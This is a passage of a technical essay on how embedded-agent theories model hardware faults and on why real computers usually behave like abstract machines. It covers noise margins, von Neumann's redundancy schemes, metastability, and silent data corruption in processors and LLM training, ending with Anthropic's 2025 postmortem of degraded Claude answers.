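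Self-AIXI still cannot represent some hardware failures, because it treats its policy and its environment as independent. Its policy can depend on the visible history, so it can represent its choices getting worse after it sees an anvil fall, but not a hidden event, such as a power surge, that disturbs the processor and the camera together. Kim and Lee prove, without the special assumptions of the original proof, that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to the best possible, provided that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, a condition known as a grain of truth. The proof assumes that the agent carries out its own policy, so it does not cover an agent whose processor sometimes does something else.

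Reflective oracles can meet that condition. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, and it answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. In 2015, researchers at MIRI used reflective oracles to define a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments in its hypotheses, so it can reason about worlds containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach that resolves the difficulties of joint AIXI, though it still assumes unlimited computing power. It adds little as an account of hardware, because a hypothesis can describe a machine that acts like the agent until noon and differently afterward, but the theory does not allow for an oracle that gives a wrong answer.

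*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Self-AIXI by giving agents hypotheses, called "universes", that each describe the agent and everything around it together. Learning about itself can therefore change an agent's beliefs about the world, and vice versa. In one such universe, a hot room could raise both the thermometer reading and the agent's rate of strange actions. Instead of using reflective oracles, the paper constructs a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

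These "embedded" agents, which predict their own actions as part of the world, are designed for cooperation rather than reliability. Typically, two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other, and each can take its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. The data are still a list of actions and percepts, so a flipped bit appears in them only if it changes an action or a percept. A universe in this framework may simulate the circuits that produce the list, but the framework doesn't require this.

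### Putting the machine in the world

Other formalisms describe the world first and then locate the agent in it. In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the agent forms joint hypotheses about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computations. Each hypothesis can describe the physical state in its own terms, so it can include voltages and cosmic rays.

In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asks Kosoy why an agent would need to describe the world from outside and then look for itself in the description. Kosoy gives the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera. For an agent like AIXI, "all pixels are black" is a very simple event, so a program in which the laws of physics change at that moment is only slightly longer than one in which they don't. A physicist would dismiss the idea that the laws change, because a covered camera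 has no special role in physics. An agent that describes the world from outside and then locates itself in it can dismiss the idea for the same reason.

To find itself, the agent asks which computations the universe is running. It takes a program, supposes that the output is 0, then supposes that it is 1, and compares what the physical world would look like in each case. If the two predictions have nothing in common, the universe is running the program. If they are identical, the agent has no evidence that it is. If they partly overlap, the universe is running the program with a probability that falls as the overlap grows. Suppose a chip displays the program's output correctly 99% of the time. An output of 0 then gives a display of 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01, and an output of 1 gives the reverse. The two distributions share 0.02 of their probability, so on the simplest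 reading the universe runs the program with probability 0.98. The chip's error rate therefore affects the agent's estimate of whether it is running at all.

The theory is less helpful once a fault has occurred. The agent can use an external computer for experiments, but if that computer returns false results, the agent can't learn from them. Kosoy therefore requires the agent to follow its policy only in histories where the computer has returned correct results and nobody has started the agent up with invented memories. Kosoy expects learning guarantees to hold under these restrictions but had not proved any in the original article. The agent's goals also ignore the hardware, since they can refer only to which computations run and what they output. Kosoy mentions a machine that computes every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays, but only to ask whether it contains two copies of the agent.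 In this theory the number of copies has no meaning, so the redundancy would matter to the agent only if it changed the chance that the computation runs.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, show when leaving the hardware out does no harm. Their agent is a region of a world like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. Some cells in the region serve as inputs, some as outputs, and the rest hold the agent's internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells are the only outside cells that can affect the internal state, the region is equivalent to an ordinary agent that stands apart from its environment, even though both are made of the same cells. If any other neighboring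 cell can affect the internal state, the proof no longer applies, and a fault can enter through that cell. The proof's condition corresponds to perfect shielding in a real computer.

A formalism can represent hardware faults even if its world is an abstract computation, as long as the world's rules can change the agent's program, or the program's results, in ways the program doesn't prescribe. In the Game of Life, for example, an agent can break down even though every cell always obeys the rule.

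Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) defines intelligence for agents that are part of their environment. In the first version of the framework, the environment contains the agent's code and memory. On each turn, the agent proposes the program it wants to be next, and the environment returns the program it actually becomes. A hardware fault is any unintended difference between the two. Such an agent can in principle predict changes to its own code, which Orseau and Ring point out AIXI and AIXItl cannot do. In companion work, they study agents whose memories the environment can alter.

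In the full version, the environment also runs the agent's code, and the agent makes no separate choices. The designers choose only a starting program of limited length, and the environment determines everything after that. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with an agent in the Game of Life that scores a point for every turn on which a pattern of cells, its "heart", stays intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the best starting program is the one that keeps it intact longest on average.

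That program may or may not contain a model of the cells it is made of. A model takes up part of the limited length, so the best program includes one only if gliders are common enough, and avoidable enough, to justify the space. Whether an agent should model its hardware therefore depends on the world, which the equation represents as a probability distribution, ρ, over what happens next. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful, and Soares objects that it explains little about learning because someone has to supply ρ in advance. Orseau and Ring themselves write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". For an agent on a real computer, ρ would have to include how often chips fail and what happens when they do.

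## Why computers usually behave like abstract machines

Computers usually match their abstract descriptions because every logic gate cleans up the signal it receives before passing it on, a process engineers call signal restoration. This is the main physical support for the view that an agent can treat a computer as an abstract machine, but it works only within limits the designers choose.

### Four voltages

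MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), undergraduate course notes, starts with a system that has no signal restoration. The brightness of each point in a picture becomes a voltage, from 0 V for black to 1 V for white. These voltages pass through a series of blocks, some of which copy the input voltage while others turn V into 1 − V. After several copying blocks and an even number of inverting ones, the picture should be unchanged, but it is slightly blurred because each block adds a small error. Later blocks can't remove the error because every voltage between 0 V and 1 V stands for some shade of gray, so a slightly wrong voltage is still a valid signal.

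Digital circuits use only two values, so a gate can treat a voltage near 0 as a damaged 0 and repair it. The forbidden region between the two bands keeps gates from having to tell nearly equal voltages apart. But if a gate outputs a 0 at the very top of the low band, the slightest noise on the wire pushes it out of the band. Engineers therefore hold outputs to a stricter standard than inputs, which takes four thresholds:

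- V_OL is the highest voltage a gate may output as a 0.
- V_IL is the highest voltage a gate must accept as a 0.
- V_IH is the lowest voltage a gate must accept as a 1.
- V_OH is the lowest voltage a gate may output as a 1.

The gaps between them are the noise margins, one for each value:

NM_L = V_IL − V_OL
NM_H = V_OH − V_IH

All About Circuits, an electronics reference site, gives voltage limits for a 5 V logic gate made in CMOS, the standard transistor technology. The gate outputs at most 0.05 V for a 0 and at least 4.95 V for a 1. It accepts anything up to 1.5 V as a 0 and anything from 3.5 V as a 1, so noise can shift either signal by up to 1.45 V between gates without causing a misreading.

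A gate that meets this standard gives a valid output for every valid input. Any circuit made by connecting such gates without loops does the same, however large it is. A designer can therefore check the voltages of each type of gate once and then work with truth tables.

### Gain

The standard also constrains a gate's gain, which is the change in its output voltage divided by the small change in input voltage that caused it. With the 5 V figures, a buffer, a gate that outputs the same bit it receives, must keep its output between 0 and 0.05 V for all inputs from 0 to 1.5 V. Its average gain over this range is at most 1/30, so a disturbance of 0.3 V shrinks to about 0.01 V. But as the input rises 2 V from V_IL to V_IH, the output must rise at least 4.9 V, so the gain there must average at least 2.45.

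The high gain in the middle drives signals away from the forbidden region, and the low gain at the ends keeps them close to 0 or 5 V. Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, put the usual boundary between high and low gain where the gain has a magnitude of one. Restoring a signal takes a device whose gain changes with the voltage, such as a transistor. Resistors and capacitors don't work because their gain is the same at every voltage. A constant gain above one would amplify the noise along with the signal, while a constant gain below one would shrink the difference between 0 and 1 at every stage.

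Suppose each stage of a circuit adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 V. Over a chain of 100 analog copying stages, the noise reaches 0.2 V, because independent errors partly cancel and their total grows with the square root of the number of stages. If every stage also outputs 0.001 V too much, those errors don't cancel, and they add another 0.1 V. In a chain of 100 logic gates, each gate removes nearly all the noise from the stage before, so the last gate receives about 0.02 V of noise, the same as the first.

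### How often noise exceeds the margin

The noise at a single gate can still exceed the margin. If the noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve, the chance of this depends only on how many standard deviations fit into the margin. The table assumes a chip with a billion gates that each switch a billion times a second, or 10^18 gate events a second.

| Noise | Margin | Margin in standard deviations | Chance of error per event | Errors on the whole chip |
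|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 V | 0.2 V | 10 | 8 in 10^24 | one every day and a half |
| 0.04 V | 0.2 V | 5 | 3 in 10^7 | almost 300 billion a second |
| 0.02 V | 0.3 V | 15 | 4 in 10^51 | one in about 10^25 years |

Doubling the noise in a chip that makes an error every day and a half leaves it unable to run any program. Widening the chip's margin by half instead means that this kind of noise never causes an error. Only a narrow range of conditions between these two produces errors common enough to notice but rare enough to tolerate, which helps explain why most computers seem either to work or to be broken.

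These numbers are reliable only if the noise follows a bell curve out to 10 or 15 standard deviations, which nobody can check by experiment. The MIT notes list several sources of noise that have little to do with a bell curve, including voltage drops along wires, interference between neighboring wires and small differences between transistors. If noise from one of these sources exceeded 0.2 V once in 10^15 events, the chip would make a thousand errors a second, and the figure of 8 in 10^24 would be irrelevant. The calculation shows that engineers can eliminate the problem of ordinary small noise, but finding out how often real chips fail takes measurements.

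### The energy cost

Wider margins need a higher supply voltage, and the energy a gate uses to switch rises with the square of that voltage. If the margins grow in proportion to the supply voltage, widening them from 0.2 V to 0.3 V multiplies the energy by 2.25. Halving the supply voltage would cut the energy by three quarters, but it would also reduce the 0.2 V margin to 0.1 V, or five standard deviations, and produce the hundreds of billions of errors a second shown in the table's second row.

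Heat alone produces some noise, because electrons in any warm circuit move at random. Freitas, Proesmans and Esposito (2021), in *Reliability and entropy production in non-equilibrium electronic memories*, calculated how often this noise flips a bit in SRAM, the fast memory inside almost all modern processors. An SRAM cell is a loop of two NOT gates that hold each other in place. When the cell dissipates a lot of power, its error rate falls exponentially with the square of that power. Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, found that the typical time between flips grows exponentially with the square of the supply voltage. If a bit lasts 10^5 basic units of time at one voltage, it lasts roughly 10^20 units at twice that voltage.

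Both papers study cells that run on very low voltages, because at higher voltages flips are too rare for their rate to be computed. An ideal inverter needs at least 0.036 V to work, and ordinary logic runs on 0.7 to 1 V. If the scaling holds at those voltages, heat practically never flips a bit in an ordinary computer, so the errors that do occur have other causes.

According to *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012), the least energy a practical switch can use scales as 2kT ln(1/p), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and p is the chance of an error. An error chance of 3 in 10^7 requires about 30kT, and 8 in 10^24 requires about 106kT, so three and a half times the energy reduces errors by a factor of more than 10^16. But the required energy grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a switch that behaved exactly like its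 truth table would need infinite energy.

An agent estimating its own error rate should be careful about relying on past experience. A rate measured at one voltage is a poor guide to the rate at a slightly lower one, and the machine's operator may lower the voltage to save power.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable gates

One way to make a computer reliable is to build it from better gates. In lectures at Caltech published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a reliable computer could also be built from unreliable gates. He assumed that each gate gives the wrong output with a fixed probability ε, independently of the others.

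Without some correction, errors accumulate. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) considers a memory that preserves a bit by sending it around a loop through one gate. If the gate errs with probability ε on each trip, the chance that the bit is still right after s trips is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. With ε at 0.5%, this is 68% after 100 trips and 50.3% after 500, barely better than a coin toss. Gács (1986), who studied the same problem in larger systems, concludes more generally that stored information decays and needs active maintenance.

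Von Neumann's first remedy is to run three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs into a majority gate, which outputs whatever at least two of its inputs agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently, the majority gate's output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two copies are wrong, and the rest of the formula accounts for the majority gate's own errors. With ε at 0.5%, an error chance of 5% drops to 1.2%. Combining three such outputs in the same way lowers it to 0.54%, and further rounds settle at about 0.51%. The error chance can't fall below ε because the last gate can always fail. If ε is 1/6 or more, the majority gates add errors faster than they remove them, and the error chance approaches 50%.

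Applying this throughout a circuit roughly triples the number of gates with each layer of depth, so a calculation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10^76 gates. The version that von Neumann could prove correct for every circuit also requires ε to be below 0.73%.

His second method, multiplexing, is more economical and has no error floor. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires meant to carry the same bit. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on and as a 0 if at most 7% are on. Anything in between is a malfunction. Each NAND gate becomes N NAND gates, each of which takes one wire from each input bundle.

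This step can increase the share of wires in error, because errors in the two input bundles may add up. A restoring stage then shuffles the wires of the output bundle, pairs them up and sends them through two more layers of NAND gates. If a fraction α of the wires was on before this stage, about 2α² − α⁴ is on afterward, apart from new errors. A bundle with 10% of its wires on comes out with 2% on, and one with 90% on comes out with 96% on. The gain is zero at both ends and about 1.5 near the dividing point of 62%, so a bundle of unreliable wires responds to the fraction that is on in the same way as a buffer responds to voltage.

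Multiplexing works if ε is below 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, von Neumann calculated that a step fails about 3% of the time with bundles of 1,000 wires, two or three times in ten billion with 10,000, and less than once in 10^18 with 20,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the components of the time.

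Modern chips achieve much the same effect without the extra gates, because an ordinary signal already consists of many electrons. In the smallest transistors that Freitas and colleagues consider, one electron shifts the voltage by about 3 thousandths of a volt, so a 0.7 V signal consists of a couple of hundred electrons, and a few stray ones make no difference. Adding redundancy is also inefficient. Murphy and colleagues made a stored bit more stable by joining several memory cells into a chain, but raising the voltage on a single cell gave the same stability for less energy.

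### How bad a gate can be

Later researchers worked out how much error any construction can tolerate, as Unger (2007) recounts in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*. Nicholas Pippenger proved the first upper limit, for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one place. If gates with k inputs fail with a probability of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), formulas cannot reliably compute some functions. Feder extended this result to all circuits. William Evans and Leonard Schulman then lowered the limit to 1/2 − 1/(2√k) by bounding how much information can get through each noisy gate (*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, 2025).

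These limits show where reliable computing is impossible, but not that it is possible everywhere below them. For formulas built from three-input gates, Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller found that the exact threshold is 1/6, the value at which von Neumann's majority gate stops helping. For formulas built from two-input gates, Evans and Pippenger showed that NAND gates suffice below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, and Unger proved that no mixture of two-input gates works at or above that threshold.

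| Result | Applies to | Two-input gates | Three-input gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pippenger's limit, extended by Feder | all circuits | 25% | 33.3% |
| Evans and Schulman's limit | all circuits | 14.6% | 21.1% |
| Exact threshold | formulas | 8.9% | 16.7% |

Unger's proof tracks how much a single input bit affects the output of each gate in the formula. At or above the threshold, this effect shrinks on average at every step, so a deep enough formula loses the bit. Unger conjectured that the same threshold applies to all circuits of two-input gates.

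Real gates fail far less than 8.9% of the time, so in practice the theory favors the adequacy view. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic* argues that once engineers can build more reliable gates out of less reliable ones, they can make errors so rare that everyone else can ignore them. The same contributor notes that wrong computations are harder to recover from than crashes.

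In his lectures, von Neumann treated error as an essential part of computing, as important to a machine's design as its intended logic. This is compatible with treating a computer as an abstract machine, because the builder models the errors so that the user doesn't have to. An agent that only uses its computer can rely on the builder's work, but one that designs hardware, or changes the conditions its own hardware runs under, has to do some of that modeling itself.

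The theorems also assume that each gate fails independently, and von Neumann's calculations assume a constant error rate as well. The lectures call the constant rate unrealistic because a gate's failures may depend on its inputs, age and surroundings, and different gates may fail at different rates.

### Deciding in time

One failure is possible even if every component is perfect. The noise margins apply only to signals in one of the two valid bands. Within a circuit, the clock gives each signal time to settle into one of them before the next part reads it. But a signal from a keyboard, a network or a chip with a different clock can change at any time, including the moment the circuit reads it.

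Circuits store such a signal in a flip-flop, which contains a loop of two NOT gates like the one in an SRAM cell. The loop is stable at 0 and at 1 and has a balance point between them. If the clock cuts off the input while the voltage is close to that point, the loop may take some time to settle at 0 or 1, a condition called metastability.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no design can rule out a failure to decide in time. He starts with the old story of a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the donkey starts at x. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. If the donkey's position after a fixed time t depends continuously on x, some starting points must leave it between the bales at that time, however large t is, even if it is long enough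 for the donkey to starve. The same argument applies to any device that has to choose between two outcomes within a fixed time, based on an input that can vary continuously.

The usual suggestion, a rule such as "if you can't decide, go left", doesn't solve the problem, because the donkey must then decide whether it can decide. Noise doesn't solve it either, because a random push that may knock one undecided device off its balance point may also knock another device onto it. The argument depends on physics being continuous in this sense. Lamport thinks quantum mechanics doesn't avoid the problem, but he has no general proof.

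An undecided flip-flop may output 2.5 V on a circuit where 0 V means 0 and 5 V means 1. Some gates then read the output as 0 and others as 1. According to Lamport, engineers overlooked the problem for years because they did not believe their circuits could produce "1/2's". In *Metastability and Synchronizers* (2011), Ran Ginosar, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, describes a spacecraft that had passed a year of tests before its power supply blew up. Two parts of the circuit had separately read the same outside signal, and one settled on 1 while the other settled on 0. This produced a state that the design had not allowed for, which switched on too many units at once.

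The standard protection is to wait. A synchronizer passes the signal through two or more flip-flops in a row, so that the first has at least one clock cycle to settle before the next one reads it. The voltage difference inside an undecided flip-flop grows exponentially, and the chance that it is still undecided after a time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ depends on the circuit. The mean time between failures is

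MTBF = e^(S/τ) / (T_W × F_C × F_D)

S is the time allowed for settling, F_C is the clock frequency and F_D is how often the outside signal changes. T_W is the short window around each clock tick in which a change can cause trouble.

Ginosar's first example is a chip with a 1 GHz clock and a signal that changes 100 million times a second. With T_W at 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), its flip-flop becomes metastable two million times a second. But with τ at 10 picoseconds and a full clock cycle to settle, the formula gives 4 × 10^29 years between failures. In another example, low voltage and high temperature raise τ to 100 picoseconds and T_W to 200. A two-flip-flop synchronizer then fails about every two minutes, even if the signal changes only a thousand times a second. A third flip-flop extends the time between failures to about four weeks, and a fourth to about 1,700 years. A system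 with a thousand synchronizers fails a thousand times as often as a system with one.

Designers can sometimes avoid the decision. In *Latch Based Design for Fast Voltage Droop Response* (2025), Srinivas, Jones and colleagues built a circuit that delays the clock when the supply voltage drops. If it is unclear whether the voltage has dropped far enough, the circuit can split the delay between two clock ticks, so it never has to choose whether to delay. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) develops another approach, which accepts an undecided signal but stops it from spreading. For example, a circuit that selects one of two values can be built to output 1 when both values are 1, even if the selecting signal is undecided. For some functions, though, such circuits grow exponentially in size, according to *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026).

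Because of metastability, the abstract machine can't exactly describe any computer that reads signals from outside. But metastability is also one of the easiest failures to make negligible, since each additional clock cycle of waiting multiplies the time between failures. An agent could safely leave it out of its world model as long as someone has chosen the right waiting time for the voltage and temperature the chip runs at.

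### What restoration does not protect

Restoration pulls a voltage back to the nearest valid level, whether or not that level is correct. If a cosmic ray deposits enough charge in a memory cell to push it past the balance point, the cell settles on the opposite value. Every later gate then restores the wrong bit as accurately as it would the right one. As with the analog picture, the error is now a valid signal for something else. Von Neumann's memory loop can likewise preserve a mistake until it happens to make another. Detecting such an error requires redundant information, such as a second copy.

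Redundancy works badly against common-cause failures. When the supply voltage droops, every transistor it powers slows down, and many gates may fail to finish before the next clock tick. If three copies of a circuit each err independently once in a million runs, a majority of them is wrong about three times in 10^12 runs. If a droop also makes all three fail together once in a billion runs, the majority is wrong more than 300 times as often, and adding more copies on the same supply won't help.

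Errors from slow gates also depend on the data. *Majority Logic Decoding under Data-Dependent Logic Gate Failures* (2015) describes a model in which a gate with too little voltage can fail only when its output is supposed to change, because a gate that keeps its old value can't be late. Repeating a calculation under the same conditions puts the same gates at risk, so two matching answers are weaker evidence that the result is correct than they would be if errors were independent. An attacker can also choose the pattern of disturbance, as in Rowhammer, and then the bell curve no longer predicts how often errors occur.

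Some physical effects bypass the signal voltage. A gate restores every 0 on its output to a voltage that the next gate treats as the same 0, but switching from 0 to 1 draws current from the supply, while holding a 0 draws very little. Restoration therefore does not stop leaks through power use, radio emissions or timing. Raising the supply voltage makes the bits more reliable, but it tends to strengthen the power and radio signals because every switch uses more energy.

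## How often computers give wrong results without notice

Noise margins keep ordinary electrical noise from causing errors, but only if every transistor on the chip works as designed. Since 2021, companies with very large numbers of computers have found that about one processor in a thousand has a defective part. Such a processor can return wrong answers for months without any error message. How often this happens, and to whom, bears on whether the abstract machine is an adequate model or leaves blind spots.

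### Why memory is easier to protect than arithmetic

A memory chip only has to return what a program stored, so a circuit can check it for errors without interpreting the data. Server memory typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. When the memory reads the word back, the circuit recounts the 1s in each group. Every bit belongs to a different combination of groups, so the pattern of mismatches identifies a single flipped bit, and the circuit flips it back. If two bits have flipped, the circuit can detect the error but not locate it. If three or more have flipped, it may pass on wrong data.

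*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that these error-correcting codes do not catch errors that arise during a calculation. If a faulty multiplier computes 6 × 7 as 43, the memory stores 43 with the correct check bits for 43, so the code detects no error. To catch the mistake, the machine has to recompute the answer, or at least some property of it.

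Comparing column sums can reveal errors in matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the time in AI training. Suppose a chip multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its columns add up to 62 and 72. Adding up the columns of the first matrix gives (4, 6), and multiplying that row by the second matrix also gives (62, 72). Rounding can make the two sums differ slightly even on a working chip, so only a larger difference indicates an error, and the check can miss small errors. It requires one extra row but works only for linear operations, and a language model also contains many nonlinear ones.

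Stored data can also become corrupted. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) recounts a six-month test in 2007 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which wrote about 97 petabytes and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or roughly one byte in a billion. A separate study followed 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months and found over 400,000 cases in which data didn't match their checksum. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, which only later scans found. Checksums did catch these errors, but arithmetic usually has no checksum.

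### Processors that pass their tests

*Cores that don't count* (2021) describes how Google discovered the problem. A large data-analysis program began to give wrong answers after a change to a software library. The new library was correct, but it relied more heavily on some rarely used instructions, which a few cores (the independent processing units on a chip) carried out wrongly. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines. One of them encrypted data incorrectly, but its own decryption exactly reversed the error. A test that encrypted and decrypted on that core would pass, but decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

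Meta's engineers traced a similar fault the same year, after a program that decompressed files began losing some of them. One core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, so the program treated a file as empty and didn't write it. The same core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. Meta then searched for more cases and found hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines.

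Large operators still report about the same share. Meta (2025) puts it at roughly one fault per thousand devices, far above the rate of errors from cosmic rays. The blog Computer Architecture Today compares this with manufacturers' target for commercial chips of 100 defective parts per million, which is ten times lower. The trade magazine Electronic Design reports 361 per million for Alibaba. These differences may be due more to the tests than to the chips, because an operator that tests longer or with more varied programs will find more defects.

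A core can fail at one calculation and succeed at the next because a defect often leaves a connection slow or weak rather than broken. A slow path causes errors only when the data make the signal on it change, as with gates that are short of voltage. Meta lists the data, voltage, clock frequency, temperature and the chip's age among the conditions that affect whether errors occur.

Course slides from the University of Cambridge distinguish hard errors, which are permanent and come from wear or manufacturing, from soft errors, which come from particles and cannot be reproduced. Defective cores mostly cause hard errors, though an engineer may need both the right data and the right temperature to make a core fail again.

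*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) measures how often chips known to be defective give wrong results. For ordinary processors, the median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about seven per chip per year. For AI accelerators, which are chips specialized for machine learning, the researchers added checks to thousands of real training jobs, covering 1% of the running time. The median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about eight per chip per year. The same chips kept producing errors.

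If one processor in a thousand is defective and a defective one errs seven times a year, the average processor makes one such error in about 140 years. But almost all processors make no such errors, while a few make them repeatedly. A model in which every step has the same small, independent chance of failing is therefore wrong for these faults, even when its average is right.

### Faulty chips in AI training

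Training a large language model uses thousands of chips together for weeks. At every step, each chip computes a gradient, which is used to adjust the model's numbers, or weights, to reduce its errors. The chips then combine their gradients, so a wrong value from one chip can affect the whole model.

When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), 419 unexpected interruptions occurred in 54 days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, the industry's term for silent errors. That is about one per 400 GPU-years, but with only six events, the true rate could plausibly be between about one per 200 and one per 1,100 GPU-years. The fleet figures predict a similar result, with about 16 defective chips in a cluster of this size and 19 wrong outputs in 54 days. Meta's count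 should be lower, since it includes only errors that somebody noticed and traced. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

Ma and colleagues were the first to train models on machines with naturally occurring faults. A cloud provider lent them 15 servers that had failed its tests for silent errors. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with every instruction in a fixed order. Healthy servers produced identical results under these conditions, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

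In the first experiment, the researchers compared the two servers' results after each part of the model's calculation, then overwrote the faulty server's values with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 faulty servers made errors. In the forward pass through the attention layers, which combine information from different words, the worst server got almost 3% of the values wrong, while another got fewer than one in ten billion wrong. Errors came in bursts separated by long stretches without any. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than a trillion.

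The second experiment compared only the gradients at the end of each step. All 15 servers deviated, though the error was never more than 5.1% of the gradient's size. One server that had rarely made errors in the first experiment now made them at every step. Ma and colleagues think the constant comparisons in the first experiment had slowed the chips down, and that less heavily loaded chips make fewer errors. If so, frequent checks can make a faulty chip seem more reliable than it is in normal use.

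Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate. When they trained models from scratch, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, was nearly identical on faulty and healthy servers, but the models' weights drifted steadily apart. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most of the faulty servers, regardless of how often those servers made errors. They conclude that an error only shifts training onto a different path, and that the training process then drives the two models apart.

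The models trained on faulty servers were usually just as good. The researchers also adapted an existing model, Mistral 7B, to question-answering tasks, including a reading test called CosmosQA. The healthy server's model scored 90.8% on that test. Shuffling the training data differently changed 6.7% of its answers, and most of the faulty servers changed fewer. But on one faulty server the loss shot up shortly before training ended, and the resulting model scored zero. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Two other servers had similar spikes earlier, and training recovered.

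Experiments that insert errors on purpose help show why most errors are harmless. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small models. The numbers were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping a digit bit changes a number by at most about half. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 or more, depending on the bit. In a first test, flipping the sign bit, a digit bit or one of the lowest three exponent bits had no measurable effect. Flipping one of the next two exponent bits made the model measurably worse, and flipping one of the highest three produced invalid numbers that spread through the calculation.

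Most of the damage came from errors in the backward pass, the part of each step that computes the gradient. The gradient's size, normally about 2, rose to anywhere from 100 to 10^19. Recomputing the latest step after a suspicious update largely repaired the damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the exponents matter most in the backward pass, but it reports lasting effects from errors in the part of the forward pass that computes which words attend to which. Its protection method adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

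Both groups inserted artificial faults, and Altenbernd and colleagues did so far more often than real hardware fails. Real faults also look different from the inserted ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual gates of a commercial-class GPU, using over three million hours of simulator time. When a fault flipped bits in a result, it more often flipped several than just one. Other faults turned results into zeros, infinities or invalid numbers.

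Defective chips are still hard to find. *SDCs in the Wild*, a 2026 study of 23 defective GPUs from training clusters at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reports that standard tests miss over 60% of defective devices. Many of the faults developed with age, so testing new chips isn't enough. But *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), from Meta, reports that the rate of failed training runs on AMD's MI350X chips fell to less than half its peak after engineers dealt with several new problems, including silent errors. Models trained on these chips and on NVIDIA's ended with losses within 0.3% of each other. This is good evidence that the AMD chips train useful models, but they could still be making silent errors, because the losses on Ma and colleagues' faulty servers also looked normal.

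### Different answers from healthy chips

A language model can also give unexpected output when its hardware works correctly. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults, none of which was a physical defect.

One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share rose to a peak of 16% on August 31. A second fault was a configuration error on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

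The remaining fault involved the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chip. Claude computed the probabilities of possible next words in a 16-bit format, but the TPU works natively with 32 bits, and the compiler by default converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the program could then produce different results for which word was most probable, and the most probable word was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around one symptom in December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of selecting the most probable words, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

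The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, much as one would expect of a defective chip. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company switched to the exact method and used 32-bit arithmetic for more of the calculation.

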